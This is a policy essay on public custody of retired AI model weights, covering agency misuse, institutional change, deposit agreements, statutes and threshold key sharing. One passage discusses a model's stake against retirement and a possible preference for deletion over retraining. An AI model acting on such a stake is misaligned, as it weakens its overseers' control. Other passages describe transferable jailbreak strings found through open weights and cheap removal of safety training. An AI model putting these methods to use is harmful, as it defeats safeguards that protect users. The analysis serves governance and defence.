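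The bureau also showed that a civilian agency can resist when the law supports it. In 1947, after the wartime provision had lapsed, the attorney general asked for census information about people suspected of communist activity. The bureau refused, according to its history. The difference between 1943 and 1947 suggests that confidentiality law mattered more than how stubborn the officials were.

In a more recent case, the Treasury Department, which oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), agreed in April 2025 to let immigration officers request addresses from the tax records of people they were trying to deport. The acting head of the IRS resigned. The officers asked for about 1.28 million addresses that summer, and the IRS gave them about 47,000 in August. In November a federal judge in Washington found that the sharing was probably unlawful and suspended it, but the officers already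 had the addresses.

Tax records have had strong legal protection since the 1970s, but a judge enforced it only after the data had been transferred. The taxpayers' lawyers could sue because the agreement became public. A model is easier to misuse secretly than a list of addresses, because officials who use the list show up at people's doors, which reveals where the information came from. Neither case involved software, and neither shows how often officials refuse such requests, since successful refusals seldom become public.

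### Whether an agency would want an old model

The most practical objection is that governments can buy better models than the retired ones. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. According to Rozenshtein, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by February 2026, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. The government didn't have to give up Anthropic's newest technology either. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency began deploying the company's Mythos model in April, a month after the Pentagon had labelled the company a risk.

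Retired models lag well behind current ones. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 about 22 months after releasing it, and OpenAI is withdrawing o3 from its API after about 20 months. An agency that took such a model from an archive would have to find suitable chips, repair the software and test the result, whereas a willing supplier could install a much more capable model within weeks. Military appropriation of a typical retired chatbot is therefore unlikely while suppliers are willing to sell.

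Some jobs don't require the best model, however. Sorting a million messages a day, at about 200 tokens each, would mean processing about 2,300 tokens a second. A single server with eight of the larger accelerators sold in 2024 should manage that with a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick. Mass surveillance is mostly work of this kind, and it is one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to permit. An agency could also use an open-weight model, so an archived one would be attractive only if it were noticeably better at the task.

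Old weights can also help an agency attack newer models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to search automatically for strings of text that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, whose weights the researchers didn't have. An intelligence agency might use a developer's retired weights to find strings that work on that developer's current products, which foreign companies and governments may be using.

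A state would have the most reason to take exceptional models. A developer might withdraw a model because it was unusually good at breaking into computers, or deposit one that it had used internally and never sold. A testing institute might also keep versions with safeguards reduced or removed, like those developers give CAISI, and an agency could use these without retraining them. Häggström would rather delete these exceptional models, and the risk that a state would appropriate them strengthens his case.

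### Whether an archive would resist better than a contractor

Supporters of public custody could reply that a developer is an unreliable custodian too. It wants government revenue, and its managers may give up a restriction when billions of dollars are at stake. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use before the ultimatum. A national archive sells nothing to the army, must by law preserve its holdings, and employs archivists, whose profession values keeping promises to donors.

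NARA's record is mixed, since it secretly helped the CIA and the Air Force withdraw declassified documents. It is also part of the executive branch, so the president can dismiss its head. If Congress passed a law like the one that overrode Richard Nixon's deposit agreement, an archivist could not cite a no-military-use clause to refuse another agency access.

AI security institutes are closer than archives to the military and intelligence agencies likely to use the models. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science and technology laboratory. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June export-control order, and CAISI's agreements provide for testing in classified settings. These links help both institutes study dangerous capabilities.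 But their staff would be used to sharing models with defence agencies, and might not see another request as a breach of trust.

Unlike a government archive or an AI security institute, a contractor can take the government to court in its own name. Anthropic did so, winning in San Francisco and losing in Washington, and is still fighting. A government archive ordered to share a model would normally have to resolve the matter inside the government. An archive might be better at refusing an informal request from a general, but an independent company is better placed to fight a formal order.

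### What an agency gains from its own copy

Judge Lin's order describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. An agency that took the weights from an archive could retrain the model and run it without the safeguards and without accepting the policy.

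Retraining a model costs far less than creating one. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid most of the safety training in a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200, without much loss of ability. Retraining a large frontier model would cost more and require better engineers, but an intelligence agency could afford the expense and hire the engineers. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the CDC had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem. An agency with its own copy could remove such refusals itself, without explaining what it wanted the model for.

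An agency with a current AI supplier may already have nearly as much privacy as one with a stolen or borrowed archive copy. Claude Gov runs where Anthropic can't see the prompts, and its monitoring only records risk scores that the company can't read. The archive copy offers much more privacy only when compared with ordinary commercial access, where the developer can look for abuse and cut off a customer.

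The more lasting gain is independence from suppliers. A supplier can refuse to renew a contract, raise its price, go bankrupt or be bought by a rival, but an agency that has the weights and some spare chips can run the model for as long as the machines last. No outsider would receive an invoice or support request showing that the work was continuing. A government that expected its suppliers to refuse a particular task might find even a second-rate model worth keeping.

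Custody adds most to the state's power when it gives the government a working copy of an unusually capable model, along with its code and notes. It adds very little if the model is an ordinary old chatbot or if nobody in government can decrypt the weights.

### If the model's interests count

Some people want developers to keep old weights because the models may matter morally. If they do matter, military or intelligence use could leave a model worse off than deletion would have. A stored model isn't running, so on most views nothing good or bad happens to it in storage. An agency that took the weights could run many copies at once, on work the model had consistently refused to do, where no outsider could look for signs of distress.

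Retraining raises a further problem, because refusing is one of the few ways a model can object to a task. If a model has preferences, training away its refusals might change those preferences or only stop the model from expressing them, and researchers can't yet reliably tell which has happened. If a model survives only as long as its psychology stays much the same, heavy retraining of the archived copy might replace it with a different model, which is the loss the archive was meant to prevent.

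Military use could also undermine Anthropic's safety reason for preserving weights, which is that models may resist retirement less if it is less drastic. A promise of storage would do little to reassure a model that objected to autonomous weapons if an army could later retrain its stored copy to operate them, and the model might prefer deletion.

Before depositing a model's weights, developers could ask the model about military or intelligence use. Anthropic, for example, could use its retirement interviews to ask each model whether it would accept government custody, and on what conditions. The answers would be weak evidence, since training and the wording of the question both affect what a model says. But collecting them would take almost no effort, and nobody could ask the original model after an agency had retrained the only surviving copy.

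## Custody through elections, reorganisations and shutdowns

A 30-year deposit that began in 2027 would span eight American presidential elections, or at least six British general elections. Most of the officials who signed the agreement would be gone within a few years. Their successors might rename the custodian, cut its budget, move it to another department or find a new use for what it holds.

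### Three things that have to last

Continuity of custody has three parts. The file has to stay complete and readable. The institution has to survive with the staff, money and legal duty to look after the file. The terms on which the developer handed over the weights, including who may run them, have to stay in force.

Each part can fail while the others survive. In 1973 a fire at a federal records centre near St Louis destroyed 16 to 18 million military personnel files, most of which had no copies, but the centre still exists. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for more than 20 years. The office closed, but universities have kept its reports online. The government kept Richard Nixon's papers safe, but Congress overrode the terms of his deposit agreement.

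Outsiders would notice some of these failures sooner than others. Closing an office makes the news, but a lost file may go unnoticed until somebody asks for it. If officials secretly break a restriction on use, the developer may never find out.

### How easily a new government can undo a deposit

The legal basis of a deposit largely determines how much effort it takes to end it.

| Legal basis | Who can end it | Example |
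|---|---|---|
| Ministerial decision | A minister or head of department, in a day | AISI and CAISI |
| Executive order | The president, by signing another order | The 2026 order on testing new models |
| Contract | Either side can break it, but may owe damages | A deposit agreement |
| Statute | The legislature, by passing another law | NARA and the UK National Archives |
| Treaty | Usually the government, after giving notice to the other countries | None for model weights |

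In the United States, a statute may be harder to undo than a treaty, even though other governments can object when a country leaves a treaty. Presidents have left treaties without asking Congress, as President Trump did in 2020 with the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights, but repealing a law requires a majority in both houses. In Britain, a statute adds less protection over a ministerial decision, because a government with a solid majority can usually change the law.

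NARA is the most secure of the American candidates. Congress created the National Archives in 1934 and made it an independent agency in 1985. Its duties are in the U.S. Code, so a president can't abolish them by order. The UK National Archives goes back to the Public Record Office, which Parliament set up in 1838, and the Keeper's duties are in the Public Records Act 1958. Ministers gave it its present name and structure in 2003 by merging several bodies, and later ministers could reorganise it again without changing those duties.

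A statute doesn't guarantee money. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment three decades ago but never repealed the law that created it, so the office still exists on paper with no staff. A law requiring NARA to preserve model weights could also remain in force without funding. Sealed copies would probably survive a few years of low funding, but a model kept running for researchers would go offline when the custodian could no longer pay for chips and engineers.

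AISI and CAISI both began as ministerial decisions, and neither seems to have been established in law since. CAISI has come closer. On 25 June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the center in law and authorise $20 million a year for it until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The bill doesn't appear to have become law, and even if it did, Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

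British ministers have promised more than they have delivered. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reported that the government, in its response to a parliamentary committee, said it would put the institute on a statutory footing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that a planned bill would have made it an arm's-length body. When an MP asked about statutory powers in July 2025, the minister, Clark, answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps.

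Making AISI an arm's-length body would protect it from a sudden reorganisation, but its records could fall outside the Public Records Act unless the law establishing the body expressly included them.

### Three years of change at the institutes

AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in April 2023, according to the OECD's policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the institute after the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. A note on Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* confirms the date.

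The government narrowed the institute's mission when it changed the name, saying the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a statement to Parliament, emphasised national security and crime. A developer that had deposited a model in 2024 for research on social harms would have found the institute less interested in that research a year later, although still just as able to store the weights.

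In July 2026 Andy Burnham, who had just become prime minister, broke up AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which would therefore take over handling AISI's records and any freedom-of-information request for its copy of a model. The same announcement moved security vetting into a new agency, so a British vault for model weights would have had a new parent department and a new vetting office at the same time.

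The Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 gives the British government a routine way to transfer property, rights and liabilities from one minister to another, so a deposit agreement need not lapse when a department is abolished. The practical disruption is harder to avoid. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) cites a consultant who works closely with the government and who said he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. A custodian moving a model to new machines that summer could easily have lost track of a step.

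The Cabinet Office announced that AISI had kept working through the move and was evaluating the latest models by 12 October. Its new place in government may not be permanent either. Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* (2026) argues that the reorganised centre of government will outlast the current administration only if ministers give it a clear core purpose.

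The American institute has been less stable. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, days after President Biden signed his order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The institute survived because the order had not created it, but it lost much of its original purpose. In June 2025 the department renamed it CAISI and gave it new tasks, including assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. By November 2026 it had a third name, CAISSI.

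Its leaders have changed even faster. The first director left in February 2025. ABC News reported that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor resigned after three months and the head of NIST took over as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office they did not name. Critics fear this will let politics influence the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

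In October the White House also gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A developer that signed an agreement in 2024 with a safety institute inside a standards agency would now be dealing with an office much closer to the people who might want to use a stored model. None of this shows, however, that intelligence agencies have taken over the center.

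These changes affected who led the institutes, whom they answered to and what they were for. Neither institute is known to have lost a model or data in the process, but the evidence is weak because neither publishes a catalogue of its holdings that outsiders could check.

### NARA since 2025

American law requires the president to choose the Archivist without regard to politics and solely for professional qualifications. The president may dismiss the Archivist but must tell both houses of Congress why. On 7 February 2025 President Trump dismissed Colleen Shogan, whom Biden had appointed. She said nobody had given her a reason. Marco Rubio became acting Archivist while remaining secretary of state, and an adviser from the Richard Nixon Foundation ran the agency day to day.

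NARA then had no Senate-confirmed head for 18 months. Trump nominated Bradford Wilson in March 2026, and the Senate confirmed him on 7 August, according to the National Archives' *Bradford P. Wilson Confirmed by U.S. Senate as 12th Archivist* (2026). Wilson, a political scientist like Shogan, had run a programme on American ideals at Princeton University. The agency says he received strong bipartisan support.

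The statute protected the office of Archivist but not the person holding it. This matters for a weights archive because the Archivist can decide what counts as a record, approve the destruction of files and agree to another agency's requests. A president who wanted a stored model could replace the Archivist with someone more willing to provide it without changing the law, although the Senate would have to confirm a permanent replacement.

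NARA also lost experienced staff in 2025, when the administration offered federal employees paid resignation and early retirement. People with other job prospects are often the first to accept such offers, and they would include anyone able to run an AI model.

Archives can also lose buildings. The Twelve Key, a blog about American archives, reported in *NARA in the News…. and What You Can Do* (2026) that Representative Kevin Mullin held a press conference in August 2026 about the proposed closure of NARA's branch in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The post also described a campaign to save the Chicago branch. In September the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet that treats the closures as an attack on history, reported in *The US National Archives to close facilities in San Francisco and Chicago* (2026) that both branches would close. Closing a branch normally means moving its records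 to another building, which makes them harder for local people to use and risks losing some in transit, but it doesn't destroy the collection.

An earlier planned closure shows how quickly these decisions can be reversed. The first Trump administration approved the sale of NARA's Seattle building, which would have sent its records to Missouri and California. A federal judge blocked the sale in February 2021, and the Biden administration withdrew approval that April. Unlike stored records, a running model would need power, cooling and staff throughout such a dispute.

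### When the money stops

The federal government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025 because Congress had not passed funding. NARA closed its museum and research rooms. During a shutdown, agencies may still employ people to protect life and property, so guards can stay at their posts. Nobody appears to have reported a loss of NARA's holdings.

A sealed model would probably come through a shutdown in much the same way. Its drives can sit in a safe for six weeks without an engineer, and guarding them protects government property. A research service would be harder to justify under that exception, so the custodian would probably have to suspend it. A good agreement would set out how staff should lock the machines and who may restart them.

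Shutdowns also create a security problem. Employees who keep working aren't paid until the shutdown ends, so a long one could put all the vault's staff into debt at once and make them easier to bribe. A custodian could reduce this risk by paying staff from an endowment, if the law allowed it. Britain doesn't have shutdowns of this kind, because a government that couldn't get Parliament to approve its spending would normally fall.

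### The removal of federal datasets

In January and February 2025, federal agencies took down thousands of web pages and some datasets, many of them on health, climate and diversity, to comply with the new president's orders. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed pages that doctors used to treat patients. A group of doctors sued, and on 11 February a federal judge ordered the health agencies to restore the pages named in the case.

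An agency that removes a page may keep the original data on its own machines, and records law still restricts deletion. In many of these cases, the file may have survived even though the public lost access. The Environmental Protection Agency withdrew EJScreen, a tool for mapping pollution against population, and outside groups put a copy online within weeks. In May the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its database of disasters that cost at least a billion dollars, but left the old entries in place. The non-profit Climate Central hired the scientist who had run the database and revived it that October.

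Unannounced changes may be a closer parallel to what could happen to a stored model. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet*, the law professor Janet Freilich and the physician Aaron Kesselheim compared earlier and later versions of 232 federal health datasets and found that officials had substantially altered 114 of them. In 106 of those, officials had changed "gender" to "sex". Only 15 of the altered datasets carried a note about the change. The numbers were mostly the same, but someone who relied on the labels could misread what the original survey had asked.

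Freilich and Kesselheim could detect these edits because outsiders had saved the earlier versions. Harvard Law School's library had also copied the government's main data catalogue, and in February 2025 it released an archive of more than 311,000 datasets, about 16 terabytes. Outsiders cannot copy closed weights as a precaution. A published hash would reveal a change to the file, but recovering the original would require another intact copy, which is an argument for having several custodians.

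### What long-lived archives have kept and lost

National archives have survived far greater upheavals than a change of president. The French national archives date from 1790 and have outlasted kings, two empires, a German occupation and four republics. The UK National Archives holds Domesday Book, the survey of England that William the Conqueror ordered in 1085. These institutions lasted partly because every new regime needed its predecessor's records of land, taxes and law. Governments would have no similar need for retired chatbots unless they came to depend on old models as evidence.

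Surviving archives can also give a misleading impression, because archives that failed no longer have collections to show. In June 1922, during the Irish Civil War, an explosion and fire destroyed most of the Public Record Office in Dublin, along with records going back to the 13th century. The institution had been there since 1867 and had a purpose-built repository, but keeping everything in one building made the loss almost total.

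Even where an archive and its files survive, lawmakers can change the terms of access. The Public Records Act 1958 kept most British government records closed for 50 years. Parliament cut this to 30 years in 1967, and in 2010 it passed a law to reduce the period for transferring records to 20 years. An official who wrote a memo in 1960 expecting it to stay closed for 50 years got much less. A developer that agreed to a 50-year seal on model weights would take the same risk.

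### Smallpox and the problem of temporary custody

Smallpox virus is the nearest precedent for governments keeping something dangerous for research. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. It had already been asking laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to a few secure sites, and a fatal laboratory infection in Birmingham in 1978 had made the request more urgent. By 1984 the only official stocks were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow.

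Both smallpox collections still exist. The Moscow collection survived the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, and in 1994 Russia moved it to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia. The Atlanta collection has survived twelve American presidential elections since smallpox was eradicated. This is strong evidence that a state can keep a small, frozen collection intact for more than 40 years. The custodians needed freezers, guards and a few specialists, which is roughly what a sealed weights vault would need.

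The record on time limits is much worse. WHO's member states intended to keep the virus only temporarily. An expert committee recommended destroying the stocks by the end of 1993, and WHO's decision-making assembly later set a deadline of 30 June 1999. In 1999 it postponed destruction to 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it allowed the two laboratories to keep the virus for further research without setting a new date. Researchers had reasonable grounds for delay, since they wanted better vaccines and drugs in case someone used the virus as a weapon. But there was always another experiment to do, and neither government wanted to destroy its stock while the other kept one.

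If the Soviet defector Ken Alibek is right, the arrangement also failed to prevent military use. Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said the Soviet Union had been producing large quantities of smallpox as a weapon during the 1980s, and that Vector had worked on it. The weapons makers did not necessarily take the virus from the official collection, but a government can look after one stock well, under international inspection, while other parts of the same government work on another.

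On 1 July 2014, scientists clearing a cold storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found boxes containing 327 vials that nobody had known were there. Six held smallpox virus, and tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. The United States had told the world that its only smallpox stock was in Atlanta. The vials dated from 1946 to 1964. The laboratory had belonged to the National Institutes of Health until 1972, when the government transferred it to the Food and Drug Administration, and the boxes seem to have stayed in the room through the reorganisation. The government destroyed the smallpox samples in February 2015.

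Probably the most useful warning for the AI security institutes is that they can lose track of copies during a reorganisation. Someone could copy a model to a drive for a test and leave in the next round of resignations, and the drive could end up in a cupboard when the office moves. The institute could then promise in good faith to delete the model but miss that copy. Keeping a register of every copy, and checking it against the drives before and after each reorganisation, would take little work compared with searching for a missing one.

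The comparison does not extend to copying. Reproducing a virus requires live samples or skilled synthesis, and a thief has to carry it away, whereas anyone with the weights can make a thousand perfect copies in an afternoon. Forty years of successful storage in two freezers is therefore better evidence of whether a state can avoid losing a collection than of whether it can prevent copying.

### How long technology companies last

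A developer that distrusts governments has to compare them with its own chances of survival. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies traded on North American stock exchanges between 1950 and 2009. They found that about half of any group disappeared from the records every ten and a half years, whatever their age or industry. At that rate, a company has about a 14% chance of remaining in the records after 30 years. Mergers and acquisitions were the most common reason for disappearing, so many of these businesses continued under other owners.

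A new owner may discard what it acquires. In 1999 Yahoo bought the web-hosting service GeoCities, then one of the most popular sites in the world. Ten years later Yahoo closed it and deleted millions of users' pages, and volunteers saved only some of them. A company that survives can also lose files. In 2019 Myspace, by then on at least its fourth owner, admitted that it had lost years of users' music, perhaps 50 million songs, while moving its servers.

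Some companies do better. In 2014 Microsoft gave the Computer History Museum in California the source code of early versions of MS-DOS, its 1980s operating system, and let the museum publish it. Microsoft had kept the code for about 30 years without any public duty to do so. Google, which owns DeepMind, is much older and richer than most AI developers, so its models are probably in less danger than those of a start-up like Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

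Companies also change the terms on which they hold model weights. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, created a profit-making arm in 2019 and converted it into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The weights stayed with the organisation, but the people entitled to profit from them changed. A promise about retired models made at its founding would have gone through two restructurings in a decade, without any sale or bankruptcy.

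Government bodies are less permanent than their reputation suggests. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis found that 62% of American federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997. A change of party in power was one of the main causes. In later work he found that agencies with more legal insulation from the president tended to last longer. By that standard, NARA, which is 92 years old, is a good choice for 30 years of custody, and CAISI is a poor one because it has no statute and now answers informally to the White House.

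What happens to a collection when its custodian closes may matter more than how long the custodian lasts. When the US government abolishes an agency, records law requires the agency's permanent records to go to a successor or to NARA, whereas a bankrupt company's files go to whoever buys them. A collection can therefore survive a closure like the Office of Technology Assessment's. But the records law probably wouldn't cover unmodified commercial weights, so a closing agency could delete them. To get the same protection for them, a developer would have to name the next custodian in the deposit agreement, before either party had reason to expect the agency to close.

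## Contract terms, laws and encryption that could bind a public custodian

A deposit agreement can name the next custodian, but a legislature can override it and a dishonest employee can ignore it. A statute binds officials more firmly than an agreement does. Encryption can stop officials from opening the weights file even when the law allows it. The table lists each risk, its main safeguard and who could defeat that safeguard.

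| Risk | Main safeguard | Who or what could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fails and its creditors claim the copy | An independent foundation holds title | A bankruptcy court, if the transfer came shortly before the failure |
| The custodian loses the file | Several copies and regular outside checks | Neglect |
| A thief copies the file | Encryption, with the key split among outside holders | Enough careless or dishonest holders, or a broken cipher |
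| Someone requests the weights under freedom-of-information law | A statutory exemption | The legislature |
| Another agency wants to run the model | A statutory ban and outside key holders | The legislature, or a government that can compel enough holders |
| The custodian secretly breaks the terms | Public access logs, with separate logs by the key holders | Officials who classify the logs, or staff who make an unlogged copy |
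| A new government closes the custodian | A right of return and a named successor | The legislature |

### Terms of the deposit agreement

The most useful existing contract is the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021), which covers the duplicate seeds that gene banks around the world store in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic. The ministry gets no property rights. It must keep the seeds in sealed boxes and may not pass them to anyone else without the depositor's instructions. The depositor can ask for them back at any time, and the ministry has a year to return them.

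Outsiders can check some of this. NordGen, the Nordic gene bank that runs the vault, updates a public register after each deposit, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Norway also reports every two years to the governing body of an international treaty on crop genetics, according to FAO, the UN's food agency. The right of return has worked in practice. In 2015 ICARDA, a research centre that the Syrian war had cut off from its gene bank near Aleppo, withdrew seeds to rebuild the collection elsewhere.

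Other terms would work poorly for model weights. The ministry can end a deposit on a year's notice if Norwegian policy changes. If its negligence ruins the seeds, it owes only the cost of packing and shipping new samples. Gene banks can accept that because the agreement normally requires them to have another duplicate elsewhere, but a developer that had deleted its own copy could not replace the weights. Disputes go to arbitration, and only a Norwegian court can enforce an award against the ministry.

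An agreement for weights should therefore list the permitted uses, such as storage, a yearly inspection and research after a fixed date, and forbid everything else, including retraining. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends giving access to weights only to people who need it and only while they need it. An archive could adopt the same rule. The agreement should also let the custodian destroy a model that proves too dangerous to keep, and require it to tell the depositor about any official demand for access to the weights.

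The seed vault may return boxes to the depositor's "successor in title". With a similar right of return, if a bankrupt AI developer still owned its deposited copy, the archive would have to hand the weights to whoever bought the company's assets. A clause ending the developer's ownership on insolvency probably wouldn't help, because such clauses are generally unenforceable under US bankruptcy law.

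The developer could instead transfer ownership of the copy to an independent foundation at the time of deposit, and the foundation could lend it to the archive. The copy would then normally stay out of the developer's bankruptcy if the company later failed. The government wouldn't own the copy either, which would make it harder to classify and less exposed to freedom-of-information requests. The foundation would need enough money to pay lawyers in 30 years, and its founding deed should stop its trustees from selling the model.

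### Who could sue, and for what

A developer or foundation that sued a US agency for breaking the agreement would normally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order the agency to carry out the agreement. The usual time limit for suing is six years, which is short if officials have hidden what they did. The agreement could set the damages in advance, since an old model's value would be hard to prove, but an agency can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided. British judges can't normally issue an injunction against the Crown in a contract case either, though they can declare that it broke the contract.

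Richard Nixon's deposit agreement is a discouraging precedent for binding a public custodian by contract. The agreement would have let him withdraw his papers after three years, according to a government summary of the *Presidential Recordings and Materials Preservation Act*. He sued to enforce it in October 1974, but *Richard Nixon v. United States* records that Congress overrode it while the case was pending.

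In June 2000, six years after Nixon's death, the government agreed to pay his estate $18 million, according to the Justice Department's *Government Announces Settlement Over Nixon Presidential Papers* (2000). The family had at one point sought more than $200 million, including interest. In 1998 an appeals court was still ordering the archive to return private items that the Supreme Court had told it to return more than 20 years earlier. Compensation may be adequate for lost property, but it wouldn't undo the military use of a model.

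Other people would have more trouble suing. In the United States, a historian who hoped to someday study a sealed model probably couldn't show the concrete injury that federal courts require. British judicial review is more open, because a campaign group with a "sufficient interest" can often challenge an unlawful decision. No court recognises a model as a party. The agreement could give a university or research association the right to enforce it, and key holders could go to court if a government ordered them to give up their shares of the key.

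### A statute for deposited weights

A statute could let judges order an agency to stop, and could make misuse a crime. American census law is a fair model for the penalties, since an official who discloses people's answers faces up to five years in prison, although Congress lifted an earlier version of that protection during the Second World War. A law on deposited weights would need to do at least the following:

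- forbid every public body to run, copy, alter or transfer the weights except as the deposit agreement allows
- exclude them from the Defense Production Act and similar powers
- exempt the weights from freedom-of-information requests, but require publication of the agreement, the hashes and the access logs
- let the depositor, the foundation and named research bodies ask a court to stop a breach

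A new American law could protect model weights under FOIA's Exemption 3 only if it expressly cited that exemption, as any law passed since late 2009 must do to qualify. It should also let NARA accept commercial models and agree to restrictions on their use, because the U.S. Code's *Material accepted for deposit* (2019) doesn't clearly allow either.

A later legislature could repeal all of this, but it would normally have to do so in public, which would give key holders and foreign governments time to object. A law therefore offers more protection than a contract, which two agencies might break under a secret memorandum.

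### Boards and judges

An independent board could decide who may open a model, but if it were a US federal body, the president could probably dismiss its members. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't bar the president from firing Federal Trade Commission members without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials.

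The decision lets the president dismiss most heads of independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Federal Reserve kept its independence in a separate ruling that day, but a board supervising retired AI models would struggle to argue that it resembles a central bank. A private board with a contractual right to inspect the vault and a share of the decryption key would be safer. The president could still replace the Archivist, but the new Archivist couldn't decrypt the weights without the board's share.

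The law could also require a judge's approval before anyone opened the file for an unscheduled purpose. The value of this approval depends on whether anyone argues against the request. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears American surveillance applications in secret and mostly from the government alone. It rejected 11 of about 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, although its judges also made the government change some requests. From 2006 it interpreted a law about records "relevant" to an investigation as allowing the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and the public learned of this interpretation only in 2013. A judge deciding whether to open a model should hear from the depositor, or from an advocate with a security clearance if the depositor no longer exists.

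### How to split a key

Threshold key sharing would make an opening depend on people outside the archive. NIST (2026) describes threshold schemes as ones in which several parties jointly perform an operation such as decryption, with the secret key shared among them. A simple two-of-three deposit would work like this:

1. The developer and an outside examiner load the model on an isolated machine and check that it works.
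2. The machine generates a random 256-bit key and uses it to encrypt the weights, code and notes.
3. The machine calculates three shares from the key and writes each one to a separate device.
4. Three holders, perhaps a university, a foundation and a law firm, each take a share. The archive takes the encrypted file, and each holder keeps a copy of that file too.
5. The examiner wipes the machine, so that nobody has the complete key.
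6. When the agreement permits an opening, two holders bring their shares to another isolated machine, which recalculates the key and decrypts the file.

Adi Shamir published the underlying method in 1979. The machine chooses a line that has a random slope and crosses the vertical axis at the key, then gives each holder a different point on it. Two points determine a straight line, so any two holders can work out the line and read off the key. A single holder can't, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere.

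Suppose the key is 42 and the numbers wrap around at 97, as hours do at 12 on a clock. With a random slope of 30, the line is y = 42 + 30x. The shares at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 72, 5 (102 minus 97) and 35 (132 minus 97). The first two holders can combine their shares to find the slope, because 5 minus 72 is −67, which wraps around to 30. Subtracting 30 from 72 gives the key, 42. The first holder alone has 72, which fits all 97 possible keys equally well. A real key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. No future computer could get the key from one share, because the share doesn't contain enough information.

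Holders can still lose their shares. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a body of academic cryptographers, held an online election in which all three trustees had to help decrypt the result. One irretrievably lost his key, and the association had to repeat the election under a rule that let any two of the three decrypt it (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) had already warned that human trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. A law firm holding a share for 50 years can lose it too, and an archive can't replace a lost model by starting over, as the association did with its election.

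The remedy is to replace shares regularly. The current holders can jointly calculate new shares of the same key, using a new random slope, without putting the key together. Shoup (2025) presents a simple scheme for this, suited to groups of up to about 13 that need it only occasionally. New shares don't combine with old ones, so a thief who stole one share in 2030 and another in 2040 couldn't reconstruct the key, provided the holders had destroyed their old shares.

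More advanced methods would let holders decrypt data together without assembling the key on any machine. NIST was still hosting preview talks on candidate threshold schemes in October 2026, so an archive that opened soon would probably have to start without a NIST standard for these methods.

Splitting a key does little good if one government can compel enough of the holders to surrender their parts. British law already lets the authorities demand decryption keys in some investigations, and people who refuse can be imprisoned. Three holders in Britain would therefore give weak protection against the British state. Holders in Britain, Switzerland and Brazil would give much more, because the British government would need the cooperation of someone abroad. Holders in countries whose intelligence agencies work closely together, such as Britain and the United States, should perhaps count as one.

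### When ciphers age

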